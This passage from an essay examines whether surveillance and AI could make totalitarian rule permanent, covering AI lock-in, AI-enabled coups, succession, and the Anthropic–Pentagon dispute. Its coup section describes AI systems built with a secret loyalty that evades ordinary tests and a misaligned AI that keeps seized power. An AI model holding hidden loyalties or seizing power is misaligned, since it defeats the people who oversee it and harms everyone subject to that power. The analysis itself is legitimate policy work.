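A government that goes back to recruiting informers depends on people who might mislead it, bargain with it or refuse to help. Rulers have always needed such people, from the soldiers who carry out their orders to the colleagues who could replace them. The last premise of the strong claim is that none of these people would restrain a power-holder once mass resistance had ended.

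80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that stays in power for centuries or millennia. A related idea is lock-in, the point after which a society's institutions or values become almost impossible to change.

### How much permanent rule would depend on surveillance

The philosopher Toby Ord gives surveillance a large role in *The Precipice* (2020), where he imagines one regime ruling the whole world. Indoctrination, surveillance and enforcement make it impossible "for even a handful of dissidents to find each other". Like the walls between the cells in Bentham's panopticon, surveillance would isolate even people who weren't afraid of it. The regime would be safe from foreign armies with or without surveillance, because no other countries would be left.

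The economist Bryan Caplan worries more about succession. In extracts from a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat", posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's fell in a war after less than 13 years. In the Soviet Union and China, the terror eased after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity". A regime could keep its future leaders away from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind countries that didn't. A world government would have no such competitors, so Caplan sees any movement towards one as the great political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession as the great technological danger. Another extract on Econlib describes one candidate, genetic testing, which would let a regime exclude citizens with the wrong predispositions "instead of searching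 for skeptical thoughts".

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more. The argument relies mainly on the durability of software. 80,000 Hours describes how a dictator might put an AI in charge of the army, the surveillance system and cybersecurity, and tell it to carry on after the dictator's death. Error correction would stop the AI's goals from drifting. Suppose the AI keeps three copies of its goals, compares them regularly and replaces any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong between checks, independently of the others, the chance that two or more go wrong is 0.03 per cent, and extra copies reduce it further. This protects the goals from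 random damage, but it doesn't help if the dictator wrote them badly or if the world changes so much that nobody can say what they now require.

Holden Karnofsky argued that lock-in could make this century exceptionally important, but later listed it among the weak points of the case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. The discussion drew on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote a longer study. That study makes lock-in look more feasible, but feasibility doesn't mean that anyone will achieve it.

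80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, Caplan's figure is about 0.5 per cent a century, so the two estimates are closer than they look, though Caplan counted only world governments. Both 80,000 Hours and Caplan acknowledge that their estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

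The 80,000 Hours estimate includes a 5 per cent chance that a dictator who had the technology and tried to lock in their rule would succeed. The figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. If people gave up because they thought resistance was hopeless, the figure would have to rise. Raising it to 20 per cent would quadruple the whole estimate.

### Soldiers, and machines that could replace them

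Mass protest matters to a ruler partly because of how soldiers respond to it. In *Will tech help totalitarians?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that governments fall when enough of the people with military power coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop people, especially its own officials, from discussing rebellion.

Soldiers and officials can't hide a refusal from whoever gave the order, so their safety depends on others refusing too. A ruler can use other soldiers to punish one who disobeys, but punishing a whole regiment requires another regiment willing to obey. Soldiers, like protesters, therefore have reason to wait for one another. Soldiers and officials also respond to crowds, as the local party chief in Leipzig did when he told his forces to hold back, so deterring mass protest would remove one of the main occasions for refusing.

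*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could do the work of people whose refusal to cooperate used to matter. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, sets out the main routes to power. Plotters might subvert an existing army, or a private group might build its own AI-controlled forces. An elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on the office. Someone developing an AI system could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone but would later help that person seize power.

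Suppose a ruler has 1,000 soldiers and needs 600 of them to put down an uprising. If 401 refuse, the uprising succeeds. If machines can do the work of 500 soldiers, the ruler needs only 100 people, so 901 have to refuse. Once machines can do the work of 600, the ruler can put down the uprising even if every soldier refuses, so the soldiers lose their influence well before the ruler has replaced them all.

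The secret police would lose their leverage over the ruler in the same way, because the software that replaced them in reading messages would have no political goals unless its developers had given it some.

A commenter on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted to the LessWrong forum objects that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system, one with goals its makers didn't intend, could then keep the power for itself. This risk gives a would-be dictator good reason to hesitate, but if the coup succeeded, everyone else would lose their say whether the dictator or the AI ended up in control.

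Even if armed machines replaced soldiers, they would need fuel, spare parts and electricity, so people would have some leverage for as long as they supplied them. Rivals may also have their own AI. The argument that AI could enable a coup is strongest if one group gets far ahead of everyone else, and much weaker if a parliament, several companies and a few foreign governments have systems nearly as good. Developers could also train AI to refuse orders to seize power, which would restore a check similar to the one provided by soldiers who refuse such orders. But whoever controls the training could remove that refusal, and a secret loyalty would be hard to detect with ordinary tests.

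### Rivals and heirs

A ruler's colleagues can remove him without a crowd, but they have to talk to each other first. Suppose a minister has to sound out four others, and each conversation has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the ruler. The plot then has a 19 per cent chance of leaking. If better surveillance raises the chance per conversation to 20 per cent, the plot's chance of leaking rises to 59 per cent. Rivals may therefore be easier to deter than a crowd, since each of them is well known and has a career to lose.

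Regime insiders have one advantage over ordinary citizens because some of them run the surveillance. The head of the secret police, for example, can leave a conversation out of a report to the ruler. A ruler could hand the monitoring to software to close this gap, but would then depend on the few people who maintain the software.

Succession would remain a possible check, because surveillance can't stop a ruler from dying. Fear makes it harder to choose an heir, since every candidate professes loyalty and the ruler can't tell who means it. The more thoroughly a regime enforces this pretense, which Kuran calls preference falsification, the less it knows about its next leader. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of a party that had punished dissent for decades, then gave up Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Reading a candidate's messages might not reveal much about someone who has been careful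 for 30 years.

Succession is the check that depends least on people's courage while being watched, but an AI successor would remove it. *Stable totalitarianism*, the 80,000 Hours overview, points out that AI systems don't die. Without such a successor, a regime that had permanently ended protest would still face a risky handover every few decades. Regimes can survive these handovers, as North Korea's ruling family has done twice so far.

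### Workers, voters and judges

Workers can put pressure on a ruler by stopping work, but a strike is open and collective, so it is exposed to surveillance much as a march is. Working badly, as people did on Saturdays in Upper Silesia, is easier to hide. Software that measured each person's output would make this riskier, but automation is probably the greater threat to workers' leverage. A strike by a fifth of workers cuts output by about a fifth if people produce everything, but by only about 2 per cent if machines produce 90 per cent. The government may prefer to wait out the smaller loss.

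Elections seem to have removed more dictatorships than protest has, but many of those elections followed mass protest campaigns. Kling, in *1984 finally has arrived*, quotes a count of 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated ten, elections unseated 19, and 15 fell in other ways. Protest was therefore decisive in somewhere between 23 per cent of cases, if none of the 19 elections depended on it, and 66 per cent, if all of them did. The count covers only regimes that fell, so it doesn't measure how often either method fails.

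Voting has a protection against surveillance that marching lacks. In a properly run secret ballot, the authorities can watch someone enter the booth and still not know which box they ticked. But voters who believe surveillance is inescapable may doubt this, and then even a fair election will understate the opposition.

A country could also keep free elections but lose some of the ideas that would have changed their results. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2018), in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, argues that new political causes "require privacy to germinate". He gives the example of marijuana, arguing that if the police had caught everyone who smoked it early on, the movement to legalise it would never have started. He admits that the full story is more complicated.

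Judges work in public, so surveillance adds little to what the government knows about their rulings. They need protection from punishment more than privacy. Courts are vulnerable because they depend on someone to bring a case, usually under their own name, and on someone to obey the ruling.

### Foreign states

Foreign leaders can still check a ruler even if everyone inside the country has given up, because they have little to fear from that ruler's surveillance. Foreign armies ended Hitler's regime, and Hungary helped undermine East Germany's by opening its border.

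Pressure from foreign governments is also unreliable, because they have their own interests and most of them trade with dictatorships. They also depend on people inside the country to tell them what is happening, and some Uyghurs abroad are afraid to report even a relative's release from prison. But a permanent regime would need to be safe from every other country for as long as it lasted. That explains why Ord and Caplan both imagine a world government, and why 80,000 Hours discusses military dominance through AI at length.

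This creates a dilemma for people who worry about other catastrophes. A strong international body might be the best way to stop someone from misusing a dangerous technology, and it might need extensive inspection powers. Caplan argues that people who turn to world government to manage such risks could help create a worse risk. 80,000 Hours takes the danger seriously but isn't sure how to weigh it against the benefits.

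### If the power-holder is a company or an AI

A company that watched everyone would have fewer ways to punish people than a government would. It could dismiss them or close their accounts, but it couldn't imprison them. Dismissal or a closed account could still deter someone who depended on the company for work, payments and messages. The police, the courts and voters would remain as checks, provided they didn't depend on the company too.

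Wiblin's list of threats suggests two ways round that condition. The company might build its own armed forces, or sell the government AI systems secretly loyal to the company's leaders. Its employees would be best placed to notice, and they can resign or talk to a journalist. But they are also easy to watch, because they do much of their work on the company's computers. If AI took over most of the research, fewer of them would be there to notice.

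If an AI system were in charge, there would be no ageing ruler and perhaps no ambitious colleagues. People would probably respond to its surveillance much as they do to a government's, since the deterrent is the expected punishment. People living under a human dictator can hope to outlive him, but people living under an AI could not expect to outlive it. Until machines can build and power themselves, however, an AI would depend on people to keep it running, and those people could refuse.

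AI systems could also be among the oppressed. *Stable totalitarianism* suggests that if they deserve moral consideration, a state might deny them rights and use them in ways that cause suffering. Surveillance of them could be nearly inescapable, because whoever runs the computers can record everything a system writes and restore an earlier copy if it disobeys.

### Setting limits while refusal is cheap

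All of these checks are easier to use before a ruler has the technology to override them. In most democracies today, a voter risks almost nothing by supporting a limit on surveillance, but someone who demands the same limit later may be watched by the system they want to remove. This is a reason to act early even if permanent rule is unlikely.

Early limits on surveillance have drawbacks. Lawmakers may ban the wrong thing or stop the police from solving serious crimes, and a later government can repeal the limits. Limits on collecting or keeping data probably protect people for longer after a repeal than limits on using it. A government that repeals a rule against searching old location records can search them immediately. If the law had required everyone to delete the records after a month, the new government would have to start collecting again and would have no location records showing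 who marched the year before.

The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for certain purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Its rules for searching recorded footage are looser. This is an important gap for protesters, because the police in Moscow and Hong Kong relied heavily on what they could do after a demonstration ended.

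In the United States, the AI company Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could use its Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said that the contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Amodei argued that some mass surveillance was legal only because the law hadn't caught up. He gave the example of the government buying personal data without a warrant, which AI can combine into a picture of anyone's life.

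The department's demand doesn't show that it was planning such surveillance. Anthropic's limit offered little protection to people outside the United States, because Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

After Anthropic refused, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's wider ban.

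A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Lin had found no articulable basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

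The dispute shows that a contract alone can do little. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. Any government can also download an open-weight model, with no supplier to object. A contractual limit can delay a buyer and draw attention to what it wants, but a law could bind every supplier and the agency itself.

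Suppliers can be deterred from resisting too. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and it told the appeals court that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other companies will have noticed. If the designation stands, the next company may accept the Pentagon's terms quietly, and the public may never learn of the demands.

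### Whether warnings spread the belief

People who warn about surveillance could help create the fear that the strong claim depends on. Someone who assumes the state is watching will be just as careful whether they got that idea from the police or from a human rights group.

In the Swiss and Kazakh experiments described earlier, people read a message similar to a warning. The effects were small and measured soon afterward, so the experiments can't show what years of alarming headlines do.

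Warnings can also turn people against surveillance, as Chen and Zhan's surveys in China suggest. In a democracy, that loss of support might lead to a law against it, and people can vote for one in secret even if they now post more carefully. People in a dictatorship have no such outlet, so the warnings may mainly make them more cautious.

Keeping quiet about surveillance would be worse for anyone at risk, because an organiser who doesn't know that the police can buy phone locations will carry a phone to the meeting. Sensible warnings are specific and describe what a system misses as well as what it catches. Learning that phones reveal who attended a meeting, and that a walk without one leaves far less of a trace, gives people a reason to take a precaution, whereas hearing only that the state sees everything gives them a reason to stay at home. No study seems to have compared the two kinds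 of warning, although the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

The argument for early limits carries the same risk, because people who have heard for years that they must act before it is too late may wrongly decide that it is already too late.
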